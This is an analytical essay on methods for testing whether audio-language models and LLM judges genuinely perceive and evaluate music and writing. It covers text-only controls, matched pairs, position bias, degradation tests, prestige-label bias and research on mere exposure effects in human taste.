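An average gain can mean that the music corrected a model's wrong guesses or only that it made the model surer of its right ones. *Don't CLAP* examined this with Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, using 400 ten-second clips. The captions for each clip differed only in which instrument had which property. One caption might describe a distorted guitar and a clean piano, and the other a clean guitar and a distorted piano. The model picked the correct caption 64.4% of the time from the captions alone, because distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos. With the recordings, it reached 68.1%.

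The researchers then split the pairs by whether the model had chosen correctly without sound. A model that relied on the recording would do about equally well on both groups.

| Property | Correct with sound, where the silent choice was right | Correct with sound, where the silent choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which instrument plays the melody | 86% | 42% |
| Which instrument enters first | 92% | 38% |
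| Tone of each instrument | 65% | 62% |

For the first two properties, the recording mostly reinforced the choice the model would have made from the words alone. When the words suggested the wrong answer, adding the recording led the model to the right one less than half the time. This fits the near-chance scores on order of entry mentioned earlier, which came from a test designed to give typical captions no advantage.

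For tone, the model's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 63.9% when it received the recordings. Yet its answers with the recordings hardly depended on the choice it made without sound, which suggests that it was using the sound. This complicates the use of gains, because a model can use the sound but misinterpret it and end up with a negative gain. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the model chose between two captions without sound but answered yes or no to one caption at a time with it.

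Another method measures how much each input affects the answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, used Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings fairly. Suppose a model's support for its answer is 0 with no input, 3 with the question alone, 1 with the sound alone and 6 with both. The question adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, an average of 4. The sound adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2, so its share is 2 out of 6, or a third. Morais and Fuentes did this for many small pieces of text and audio, and ignored whether each piece raised or lowered support for the answer.

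On MuChoMusic, the older model Qwen-Audio answered 44% to 47% of questions correctly, with a sound share of 0.21 to 0.23. MU-LLaMA had a sound share of about 0.5 but answered only 30% to 32% correctly. A larger share evidently doesn't mean better listening, since sound can move an answer in the wrong direction. A model with a small share can still use the sound. When Qwen-Audio correctly identified a bell, the part of the recording containing the bell was among those that most supported the word.

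The share for Qwen-Audio rose to about 0.73 when it described clips instead of choosing among answers. But free description has a drawback as a test, because models get a lot wrong in their descriptions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, in *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models*. According to a program that detects voices, between 46% and 61% of the models' checkable claims about vocals contradicted the recording. The same models were right 76% to 90% of the time when asked directly about vocals.

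Direct questions can also give misleading scores. SALMONN, one of the nine, answered "yes" to 99% of the questions whose correct answer was "no", but still scored 95% on questions about instruments because most of the instruments asked about were present. As with altered melodies, the remedy is to include enough questions with each correct answer.

### Reading the notes in silence

GPT 6 Astra scored 93.2% from text alone, so the score isn't evidence of listening. Carone and colleagues argue that success with lists of notes shouldn't count as musical understanding, because people experience music as sound and a list of notes leaves out fine timing, articulation and expression. This objection is weaker for PianoBench, whose lists include loudness at 12 levels and timing to a hundredth of a second. That covers much of what a pianist controls, but a similar list for a singer would omit most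 of what makes one voice more beautiful than another.

Musicians also read scores silently, and people accept that they grasp the music. The usual explanation is that they hear it inwardly, an ability that *Bi-temporal processing in music notation reading* calls audiation. Beethoven used it to compose the Ninth Symphony when he was nearly deaf. *Mental Effort When Playing, Listening, and Imagining Music* cites research in which the electrical activity of trained musicians' brains looked the same whether they read notes or heard them. Hopkins amends the acquaintance principle so that a person may judge a melody by imagining how it would sound.

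People develop inner hearing through explicit teaching and a lot of practice, according to *Music performance as knowledge acquisition*. It also has observable effects. In *Auditory and motor imagery modulate learning in music performance*, pianists learned new pieces without hearing them, and those with better auditory imagery recognised the music better afterwards.

But silently reading music may not always involve inner hearing. *Visual processing of musical syntax and its relationship to sight-reading ability* found that expert readers' sensitivity to predictable harmony on the page did not depend on their measured skill at inner hearing, or audiation. They may have processed the harmony as abstract symbols, much as a language model presumably does. Or the experts may have been too similar in audiation skill for any difference to show.

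We can reasonably conclude that a model which answers well from notes has grasped something real about the music, which is how its notes relate to each other. A silent reader grasps this too, but can also connect those relations with sound. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which takes in both notes and sound, got 88.8% from notes and 64.0% from sound. A pianist with those results could analyse a score but would recognise little of it in the concert hall, like the model imagined earlier that can explain scale degrees but can't find one in a recording.

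Speed is another difference. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 70.4% from notes when it answered immediately and up to 88.0% when it reasoned first. A student who counts the semitones between a chord's notes can name the chord correctly without following the music as it plays.

One of Bradshaw and colleagues' training experiments suggests that a model has to learn the link between words and music from examples that contain both. They trained copies of a small open model on thousands of hours of piano lessons, with the notes written as text. One copy received the teachers' commentary and the notes in separate documents, and its PianoBench score did not improve when it had the notes. Another received the same material in its original order, with each remark next to the passage it described, and scored 10.4 points higher with the notes. If this holds more widely, a model trained on any number of reviews and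 scores in separate documents could still fail to learn which sounds the critics were praising.

A researcher could test whether a model connects written music with its sound by giving it a new score and two recordings, one of that score and one with a few harmonies changed, and asking which recording matches. A musician with a good inner ear could tell. The researcher could also ask which of two ways of spacing a low chord will sound muddy, and check the answer with listeners. A model that passed both tests would have made the connection, whether or not anything in it resembles hearing.

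### The same control for ratings of quality

These tests measure perception. Someone could answer all 250 PianoBench questions correctly and still have bad taste in music, because the questions cover things like what the left hand is doing and never whether the passage is good. The no-music control can be just as useful for ratings, though, because words alone can predict quality too.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts, four systems each generate a clip from every prompt, and people rate the 400 clips. Some prompts lead to better music than others, perhaps because the systems handle piano lullabies well and brass bands badly. If these differences between prompts account for 36% of the variance in people's ratings, a model that reads only the prompts but has learned the average rating for each would correlate with people's ratings at 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) and so appear to judge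 music fairly well.

Removing the music would expose a model that answers from words, because its ratings would stay the same. Comparing clips made from the same prompt is a better test. The words are identical, so a model that relies on them can only guess, and it will agree with people on half the pairs. If a model given the audio agrees on 65%, the extra 15 points must come from the sound. With published recordings, the researcher also has to withhold titles and performers, and even then a model may recognise a famous recording from its sound and repeat what critics wrote about it.

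The researcher should also include some clips of silence or noise and let the model decline to rate them. The text-only models that Zang and colleagues tested often declined, correctly, until someone told them to guess. A model that gives four stars to a silent file doesn't even have testimony to go on, so Meskin would have as much reason as Wollheim to reject its verdict.

Beating the control shows only that a rating depends on something in the sound. A judge who rated only how clean the recording was would beat it easily, because the prompt doesn't reveal the hiss in the clip.

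## Testing whether verdicts follow the work when familiar cues are removed

A researcher could expose a judge that grades only recording quality by playing it two performances with equally clean sound, one good and one dull. These form a matched pair, two works made equal on surface cues so that they differ only in the quality being tested. Researchers have done more of this with writing than with music because texts are easy to collect and edit.

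### Pairs matched for correctness and length

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) describe WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. A filter removed texts with bad grammar, factual errors or clear departures from the task, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the set if at least two of its three annotators agreed on the better text, the two texts' scores differed by at least a point, and their lengths were not too far apart. These steps were meant to leave only differences in originality, style and emotional force.

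Most models did little better than guessing. The table gives averages worked out from the published results for each model.

| Kind of judge | Models | English | Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that return only a score | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| General language models asked to choose | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 53.7% |
| Reward models that reason before choosing | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

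The first figure in the last column matches the paper's, and the second is within rounding error of its 53.9%. The third is very different from the paper's headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that reason first. That was the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two models of its type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative work requires explicit reasoning, but all three models reason first, so reasoning can't explain why one is so much better than the others. General models that reason at length had no advantage, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. Fein and colleagues had already found that written reasoning could make a trained judge of forum stories less accurate. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that reasoning judges did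 better on held-out pairs of similar stories, though they lost that lead when the researchers used them to train a writing model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that a judge with only two options can also pick the right text after an unreliable critique.

The preferred and rejected texts were imperfectly matched for length. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the gap. A judge that favoured length would probably have scored higher because of this gap, so it does little to explain why some models failed, but it may have helped the one that succeeded. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred text was shorter would show whether it did. The results may also contain a copying error, because two unrelated reward models have identical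 English scores in seven of the eight genres.

Accuracy also varied widely by genre, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on shallow, genre-specific rules. Some of the variation comes from small samples. The scores for Chinese poetry move in steps of one eleventh, so there were apparently only 11 pairs, and the range from 18.2% to 81.8% runs from two correct answers to nine. Random guessing would give two or fewer correct answers about 3% of the time, so one score that low among the 21 models tested would not be surprising.

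The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss. Of the 14 general models, 13 scored below 50%, and three agreed with the annotators on only four of about 23 pairs. Random guessing would do that badly less than once in 700 tries. A model that is wrong this consistently must be detecting a real difference between the texts but counting it in the wrong direction. This may be partly because the models and the annotators had different instructions. The models' instructions were to weigh creativity, style and emotional resonance, while the annotators' guidelines for scripts also covered stage directions, sets, sound effects and props.

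### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave 263 of these pairs to later models. Each model saw every pair in both orders. If it chose the text in the same position both times, it was right once and wrong once, so those pairs add exactly 50% to the average. With s as the share of pairs where the choice depended on position, and a as the accuracy on the rest,

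overall accuracy = 0.5 × s + a × (1 − s).

Solving for a gives the last column of the table, assuming that the models always named a winner.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Choice depended on position | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |

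Kimi and DeepSeek have similar overall scores for different reasons. Kimi's preferences were consistent but only sometimes matched the annotators'. DeepSeek usually chose by position, but on the hundred or so pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, it agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time. Asking DeepSeek about each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers would make it a fairly good judge of a minority of pairs, but doing the same with Kimi would help little.

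A steady preference is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) also found this in a comparison of 30 pairs. Its judge kept the same preference about creative quality in 83.3% of pairs when the order changed, but agreed with a human reviewer in only 40.0%. On whether a text had followed its instructions, the judge was less steady (76.7%) but agreed with the reviewer more often (63.3%). Because ties were allowed, guessing would not produce 50% agreement.

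WritingPreferenceBench contains only text by models, and comparisons with human writing may be harder. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that an automatic evaluator of stories was right on 94% of pairs where models wrote both stories, but on only 54% where a person wrote one of them. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sections of academic papers, then judged them against the sections human experts had written. They preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases.

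The researchers assume that the experts' sections were better, which is plausible but would be more convincing if readers had judged them without knowing who wrote them. They reversed the result by tuning the scoring criteria until human sections ranked first, and the new criteria also worked on papers outside the tuning set. But the tuned criteria could succeed by detecting human authorship, which would replace one surface cue with another. It also isn't clear why the judges originally preferred the models' prose. Predictable wording is an obvious possible explanation, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of training made models' own stories more predictable while barely changing how much the models favoured predictable stories when judging.

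### When matching is impossible

Sometimes a cue and quality are so closely linked that few matched pairs exist. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite the weaker outputs to be longer than the stronger ones and asked the same annotators to judge again.

Suppose people choose the better output 67% of the time when it is longer and 57% of the time when it is shorter. If length adds as much in the first case as it subtracts in the second, then quality adds 12 points to the 50% expected by chance, and length adds or subtracts 5 (50 + 12 + 5 = 67 and 50 + 12 − 5 = 57). This calculation assumes that the rewriting changed only length, and the researchers concede that it may have changed more. A longer answer may also contain more useful analysis, so some of those 5 points may reflect quality.

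Another approach is to collect only pairs where the cue is misleading. *BiasReducer* (2026) selected 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A judge that favours length does badly on this test, but one that favours short answers would get a perfect score, so the result means little unless the judge is also tested on pairs where people preferred the longer answer.

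Researchers should also report how well a simple formula does on the same works. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven language models and five people rate 200 short literary texts in Persian. The models' ratings of attractiveness had an average correlation of just 0.07 with people's. The correlation was higher for originality (about 0.40), but measures based on word statistics roughly matched or beat the best model on originality, fluency and elaboration. Counting varied vocabulary requires no understanding of a poem, so a model that does only as well as such a count provides no evidence that it understands one.

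### Making a good passage worse

A degradation test worsens one feature of a good work to see whether the rating falls. The two versions share an author, a subject and most other cues, so they match more closely than any two separate works a researcher could find.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, did this with passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. He rewrote each passage in six ways and had a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, rate every version out of 10 in five runs. A second model, QwQ, rated them once. The originals scored 9 or 10.

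| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The averages hide large differences between authors. Making the voice generic lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. Simplifying the sentences lowered Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points. Flattening the rhythm lowered his by 5.4 points but Morrison's by only 0.2. A critic might well say that Woolf depends on her voice more than Orwell does. A judge that deducted a fixed amount for each kind of edit would not have produced this pattern.

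The edits were of different sizes, so we can't conclude that the models' ratings depend on structure and hardly at all on words. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" leaves most of a passage unchanged, while rewriting it in a neutral voice may change every sentence. Two of the edits also overlap, since breaking long sentences into short ones alters both rhythm and structure. And no human readers rated the versions, so nobody knows whether losing the imagery from *Beloved* should lower a rating by half a point or by four.

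The test also needs harmless edits, because the models were almost certainly trained on these passages and could give a lower rating to any change from the original wording, even an improvement. A good editor could change as many words as the degraded version does without making the passage worse. If the rating fell just as far for the edited version, the model would be responding to the change in wording rather than the loss of quality.

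### When the model knows the author

The most serious problem with the experiment is that the model can recognise the texts. In an earlier part of the study, DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts, from opening pages of famous novels to anonymous forum posts, and wrote out its reasoning. It named the author or work for four of the five literary texts. Of one essay it wrote, "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately". The four it recognised averaged 9.5, and the one it didn't, by James Baldwin, got 8.

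Moëll argues that a model grading by reputation would have given the degraded versions high marks too, but this follows only if the model still recognised them. The version of *Beloved* with plainer words begins "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger", which anyone who knows the novel would recognise immediately. The version with every change begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings", which could be by anybody. A model that graded only by reputation would show the same pattern of results, because the edit that caused the smallest loss left the source easy to identify and the one that caused the largest loss hid it.

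He tried to separate the two explanations with pastiche, writing five new passages in the manner of the literary authors but on unfamiliar subjects. Across five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8. But Moëll readily admits that his imitations are worse than the originals, so

gap in rating = difference in quality + bonus for being recognised.

The 1.5-point gap includes both the difference in quality and any bonus for Morrison's reputation, and the gap alone can't show how large each one is. If good readers would score the pastiches 1 point lower, the bonus is half a point, but if they would score them 1.5 points lower, there is no bonus. Better pastiches would reduce the difference in quality, but a convincing imitation may resemble Morrison's work enough to get some of the bonus too.

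Unpublished work of known quality would remove the confound. A literary magazine could supply stories it had accepted but not yet printed, along with some it had rejected. Several editors would rate them without seeing the authors' names. Neither the stories nor reviews of them could be in a model's training data, so degrading the stories would test the model's response to the writing alone. Moëll recommends a similar approach, using work by accomplished authors outside the canon.

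Researchers could also use the same stories to measure the recognition bonus. Suppose readers who recognise neither text give a famous passage and an unpublished one 8.5 each. If the model gives the famous passage 9.5 and the unpublished one 8.5, the recognition bonus is one point.

### Information that should change a verdict

A good judge may need to know more about a work than its words or notes. In *Categories of Art* (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on the category in which we perceive it. A feature is standard for a category if it helps to place a work there, variable if it differs from one member to the next, and contra-standard if it tends to exclude a work.

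Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas, which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces in relief, some jagged and some rolling. We expect paintings to be flat and to differ in their figures, so Picasso's picture looks violent to us. People in this society expect the same figures every time and look for differences in the surface. They would see Picasso's picture as an unusually flat guernica, and might find it cold, lifeless or restful.

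He also gives the example of the piano. A note starts to die away as soon as the player strikes it, so no pianist can sustain a line as a singer can. We still hear some piano passages as lyrical because we compare them with what pianos usually do.

A judgment can be wrong only if some categories are more correct than others, because otherwise a critic could always find a category that made the judgment true. Walton therefore gives four considerations that count towards a category being correct: the work has relatively many features that are standard for the category, the work is better when perceived in that category, the artist intended it to be perceived that way, and the artist's society recognised the category. The last two are historical facts, which a listener may need to be told.

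Levinson applies similar reasoning to time, arguing that *Pierrot Lunaire* would be more eerie if Strauss had composed it in 1897. His second example, in *What a Musical Work Is* (1980), is Brahms's Second Piano Sonata, which shows the influence of Liszt. An identical sonata by Beethoven couldn't have been influenced by Liszt, and would have a visionary quality that Brahms's lacks. Levinson concludes from such cases that a musical work isn't just a structure of sounds, because two works with the same structure can differ in their qualities.

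The philosopher Julian Dodd disagrees. He thinks works that sound exactly alike are the same work, and that originality belongs to what the composer did. On his view, we should admire Strauss more without hearing the piece as any more eerie. A tester should ask separately how original, how eerie and how good a piece is, and doesn't have to decide which philosopher is right. Levinson expects the date to affect more of those answers than Dodd does.

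Both would agree that the effect of a date depends on the work. Music that was daring in 1897 might be routine in 1950, and a waltz in the style of the 1890s would be less original if someone had written it last week. A judge that prefers one date whatever the music is not considering how the date bears on the work.

### Labels that should not

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented labels affect language-model judges. They showed six judges 100 pairs of stories from *LitBench* with an invented label on each story, then swapped the labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when the second story had it.

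| Judge | "2025" over "1950" | Human author over language model | Educated author over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity had little effect. The judges rarely mentioned any label when they explained their choices. All six models are now old, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current judges.

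The effect of education is the clearest fault. An author's education doesn't place a story in a different category, yet Qwen3's choice often depended on it. Marioriyad and colleagues treat the date as equally irrelevant. Levinson's argument gives some reason to disagree, but it doesn't justify how these judges used it. All six tended to favour the recent date, whereas an early date should sometimes count in a story's favour, as it does for Strauss, and the effect should vary from story to story.

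An author's education is a poor basis for judging a story one has just read, because the same words would get different marks depending on who was said to have written them. It can help predict a verdict or the winner of a literary prize, because educated people probably write better stories on average, and a judge that is unsure between two stories might reasonably use it for that reason. But if a judge still followed the labels after being told they were assigned at random, its verdicts could not be defended as a reasonable use of evidence.

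Cues outside the work sway people too. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* argues that expectations from social influence and context affect our verdicts so widely that we can never be confident we are responding to the work itself. Repeated exposure can also affect them. If people give a story higher marks when its author is labelled "educated", a model that does the same matches their behaviour by copying a mistake. The people who set the standard should therefore rate the works without false labels.

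### Poems that broke the rules

Judges can also ignore information they should use. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had six small open models write about 15,000 poems in Tang dynasty forms, which fix the number of characters per line and restrict rhyme and tone. The same models then scored the poems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including prosody (rhyme, tonal pattern and rhythm). Two specialists in classical Chinese poetry scored 150 poems by the three models the others had rated highest.

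The model judges had scored those three close together. The specialists gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.53 and Gemma's 3.76, mainly because of prosody, where Qwen averaged 4.46 and Gemma 1.72. Gemma often wrote quatrains with seven characters to a line when the task called for another form, and one of its lines about old dreams ends with the English word "blown". The model judges' scores did not reflect these failures. On Gemma's poems, their prosody scores correlated with the specialists' at −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while their theme scores correlated at 0.62.

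In Walton's terms, the judges failed to apply a category they had been given. The scoring instructions named the form of each poem, and a line with too many characters is contra-standard for a five-character form, though the same line might be good in a poem of another form. A judge who knows the form's rules can find the fault by counting characters, without refined taste.

A shared blind spot explains the result better than the echo chamber Ma and colleagues describe, in which models with similar training confirm one another's mistakes. The models never saw one another's scores, and Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek marked their own poems lower than the other judges did. Either way, averaging the verdicts of six models doesn't correct an error that all six make.

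The scoring instructions may also have misled the judges, because they labeled the poet being imitated simply as "Poet". A judge told "Poet: Du Fu" might have taken a machine's poem for the work of one of the most revered poets in Chinese and scored it higher for that reason, whereas the specialists worked from anonymous copies. The experiment can't show whether the judges missed the broken rules or noticed them but scored the poem well anyway because of the name. The specialists' scores also have limits, since one of the two specialists was an author of the paper and most poems had a single rater.

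### Crossing category, prestige and quality

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the work's true category, its false prestige and its quality. Parallel fifths, in which two voices move together while staying a fifth apart, are a convenient musical example. They are a fault in a Bach-style chorale, because the voices stop sounding independent, but are normal in a Debussy-style prelude.

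Suppose a composer writes 20 short chorales and 20 short preludes. Each piece has three versions: the original, one with parallel fifths added, and one with a duller melody. Software performs them all from the score, so the sound is equally clean. The model rates each version twice, and is told once that the composer is a celebrated prizewinner and once that the composer is a first-year student. Both descriptions are false, but the model is always told the true style. This gives 240 ratings, each from a separate session. Trained listeners rate the same music and are told the style but not who composed it. No listener hears two versions of the same piece.

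The figures below are invented, in points out of 10, to show how different judges would look.

| Judge | Loss from fifths, chorales | Loss from fifths, preludes | Loss from dull melody | Gain from famous name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained listeners | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | no name given |
| Follows the work | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Ignores the category | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Follows the name | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

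An ordinary test using only chorales could not distinguish the second judge from the third, because both mark down the fifths and the dull melody about as much as the listeners do. The preludes show that the third has learned a rule without learning where it applies. The fourth might still do well on famous recordings, where a great name usually accompanies a good performance.

Repeating the experiment without naming the style would show whether the judge needs that information. A trained listener can recognise a Bach-style chorale by ear, and a model that could do the same would still mark the fifths as a fault.

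The researcher should also compare how far the same fault lowers the mark under each name, because prestige can change how a judge treats faults as well as raise every mark. Critics sometimes hear daring in a master's work where they would hear a mistake in a student's. If parallel fifths lower a chorale's mark by 1.5 points when it is attributed to a student, but not at all when it is attributed to a prizewinner, the judge can hear the fault but penalizes it only under the student's name.

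## How exposure and training shape taste, and whose judgments a model should match

Trained listeners who object to parallel fifths in a chorale have usually heard many chorales without them, and perhaps that is the only reason they object. If people like whatever they have encountered often and call it good, then merit is just familiarity, and a model that tracks familiarity leaves out nothing about merit.

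### Liking what is familiar

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after repeated encounters. It can occur even when people don't remember the encounters. The psychologist James Cutting (2003) suspected that this effect helps famous paintings stay famous. He put together 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, matching each pair for artist, subject, style and approximate date. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the pictures in 980 books.

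Shown pairs of pictures, 166 students preferred the more often reproduced picture in each pair 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of them. Students who had taken an art history course showed the same preference as those who hadn't.

Publishers may tend to reproduce better pictures, so the students could have been judging quality. Cutting also tested children aged six to nine, who chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. Children that age have seen little art, which could explain the result, but they may also lack the experience they would need to judge a painting.

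His last experiment is more convincing. At the start of each of 21 lectures, he showed another class a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, the less reproduced picture of each pair appeared four times and the other appeared once. When 116 students then chose between them, the more reproduced picture got 48% of the choices, compared with 57% for the same 51 pairs in the earlier class. In the formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices, these brief exposures moved the more reproduced picture from 0.28 points ahead to 0.08 behind, a drop of 0.36 points.

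Both classes chose between the same pictures, so quality can't explain the change. Cutting proposed that exposure inside and outside the classroom could account for all of his results. But he had closely matched the pictures in each pair, so they may have differed little in quality, and other influences could have had more effect. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a reply to the philosopher Bence Nanay, he says he never denied that quality matters, but left it out because he didn't know how to assess it.

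### Pictures that lose by familiarity

If exposure alone makes people like pictures, it should make them like bad ones too. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested this with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American artist whose work many critics despise. It compared them with little-known paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais that had roughly similar subjects and colours.

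According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* adds that students saw some paintings once and others four or five times, and that a control group rated them without being shown them beforehand.

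The more often students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. For Millais, Leeds and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) report that liking rose with exposure, while the Tennessee release reports no significant change. Average liking for Millais probably rose, but by an amount that could be due to chance, so the fall for Kinkade is the more reliable result.

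Meskin compares Kinkade's paintings to a badly made ale, whose faults a drinker may miss at the first sip but not after a few glasses. On this explanation, exposure gives people time to notice what is in a picture, and what they notice determines whether they like it more or less. Familiarity alone should have made people like the Kinkades more.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one bad painter, Kinkade, and one good one, Millais. They differ in period and nationality as well as quality, and Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* notes that more of the students had heard of Millais. Kinkade's paintings might also resemble one another so much that students tired of them sooner. Cutting objects that a claim about bad art needs at least two bad painters with parallel results, and two good ones, all from the same period. He still accepts that exposure may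 work differently on good and bad art.

*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* suggests repeated viewing as a rough test of quality, since people should come to like bad art less. But while planning a follow-up, the researchers dropped the painter Armen Eloyan from their candidates for bad art because they had come to like his pictures. If researchers discard every bad painting that people come to like, the remaining ones are bound to support the theory. They could avoid this by having critics choose the paintings in advance and then keeping them all.

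Other experiments suggest that the way people encounter art affects how much they come to like it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they merely became familiar with them. *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) found that students rated some abstract paintings higher after a lecture with images of stained tissue, which is hard to explain by their noticing merits in those paintings. An art history lecture raised ratings of all the art shown. Exposure evidently affects taste both by making things look familiar and by teaching people what to look for.

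A model that tracks fame would fail a test of how people's ratings change with repeated listening. Researchers could choose 100 unknown songs, have people rate each one on the first and fifth hearing, and ask the model which songs' ratings will rise and which will fall. Because the songs are all unknown and people hear them equally often, familiarity would predict much the same change for each. To do well, the model would have to distinguish songs whose one clever effect wears off from songs that reveal more detail each time.

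### Learning a new musical system

Almost everyone has heard so much music by adulthood that experimenters can't isolate the effects of that exposure. Kathios, Sachs and colleagues (2023), in *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, avoided the problem by using the Bohlen–Pierce scale. Most musical systems are built on the octave, a doubling of frequency. The Bohlen–Pierce scale instead divides a tripling of frequency into 13 equal steps, so each note has 3^(1/13), or about 1.088, times the frequency of the one below. One step is nearly one and a half semitones on a piano.

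Across nine studies with 1,185 people, listeners came to prefer melodies they had heard more often and endings that followed the musical system's rules. American and Chinese listeners learned in similar ways. In the first study, 169 Americans spent 22 minutes listening to eight 20-second clarinet melodies, two of them twice and the others 4, 8 or 16 times. To keep people listening, the researchers asked them to press a key whenever a note wobbled. The participants then rated the eight melodies again, along with two new ones and a version of every melody with an ending that broke the rules.

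The two new melodies help to separate learning from memory. Listeners have not heard them before, so memory can't explain a preference for their proper endings. Such a preference suggests that listeners have learned how the system works.

But people can learn a musical system without coming to like it. In earlier experiments, Psyche Loui, one of the same researchers, played people about 400 melodies, counting repeats, in an invented system. Those who heard 15 melodies 27 times each could apply the system's rules to new melodies, but they liked familiar, new and rule-breaking melodies equally well. Those who heard 10 melodies 40 times each preferred the familiar ones but couldn't apply the rules to new ones. *Melodic contour supersedes short-term statistical learning in expressive accentuation* reports a similar result. Nearly all its listeners learned the regularities of an invented style,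 but this learning barely changed which notes they liked to hear stressed.

### Teaching a model an unfamiliar style

Researchers have long used small neural networks to study how people absorb the scales of their culture, as in *The acquisition process of musical tonal schema*. The same approach can test judgment if a model and a group of people are introduced to the same unfamiliar style.

Suppose a composer invents a scale and two sets of rules for it, A and B, such that any ending that follows one set breaks the other. Half the listeners hear 30 minutes of melodies that follow A, and the rest hear 30 minutes of melodies that follow B. An audio-language model receives the same A recordings in half of its sessions and the same B recordings in the other half. The listeners and the model then rate new melodies, each with an ending that follows A and one that follows B, for how good they are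 and how well they fit the style.

Some endings may sound better to anybody, whatever they have been listening to. The effect of learning is therefore

(A ending − B ending, after hearing A) − (A ending − B ending, after hearing B).

Suppose people who heard A rate its endings 4.0 on average and B's 3.6, while people who heard B rate A's endings 3.8 and B's 3.9. A's rating minus B's is 0.4 in the first group and −0.1 in the second, so the effect is the difference, 0.5 points. A model that judged only the sound of the endings would have the same gap after both kinds of exposure, so its effect would be zero. A model that only remembered melodies would prefer the ones it had heard, but its effect on new ones would also be zero. If the effect appeared in a model's ratings of fit but not of quality, the model would have learned the rules without using them to evaluate the music. The listeners'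 own ratings would show whether people do the same.

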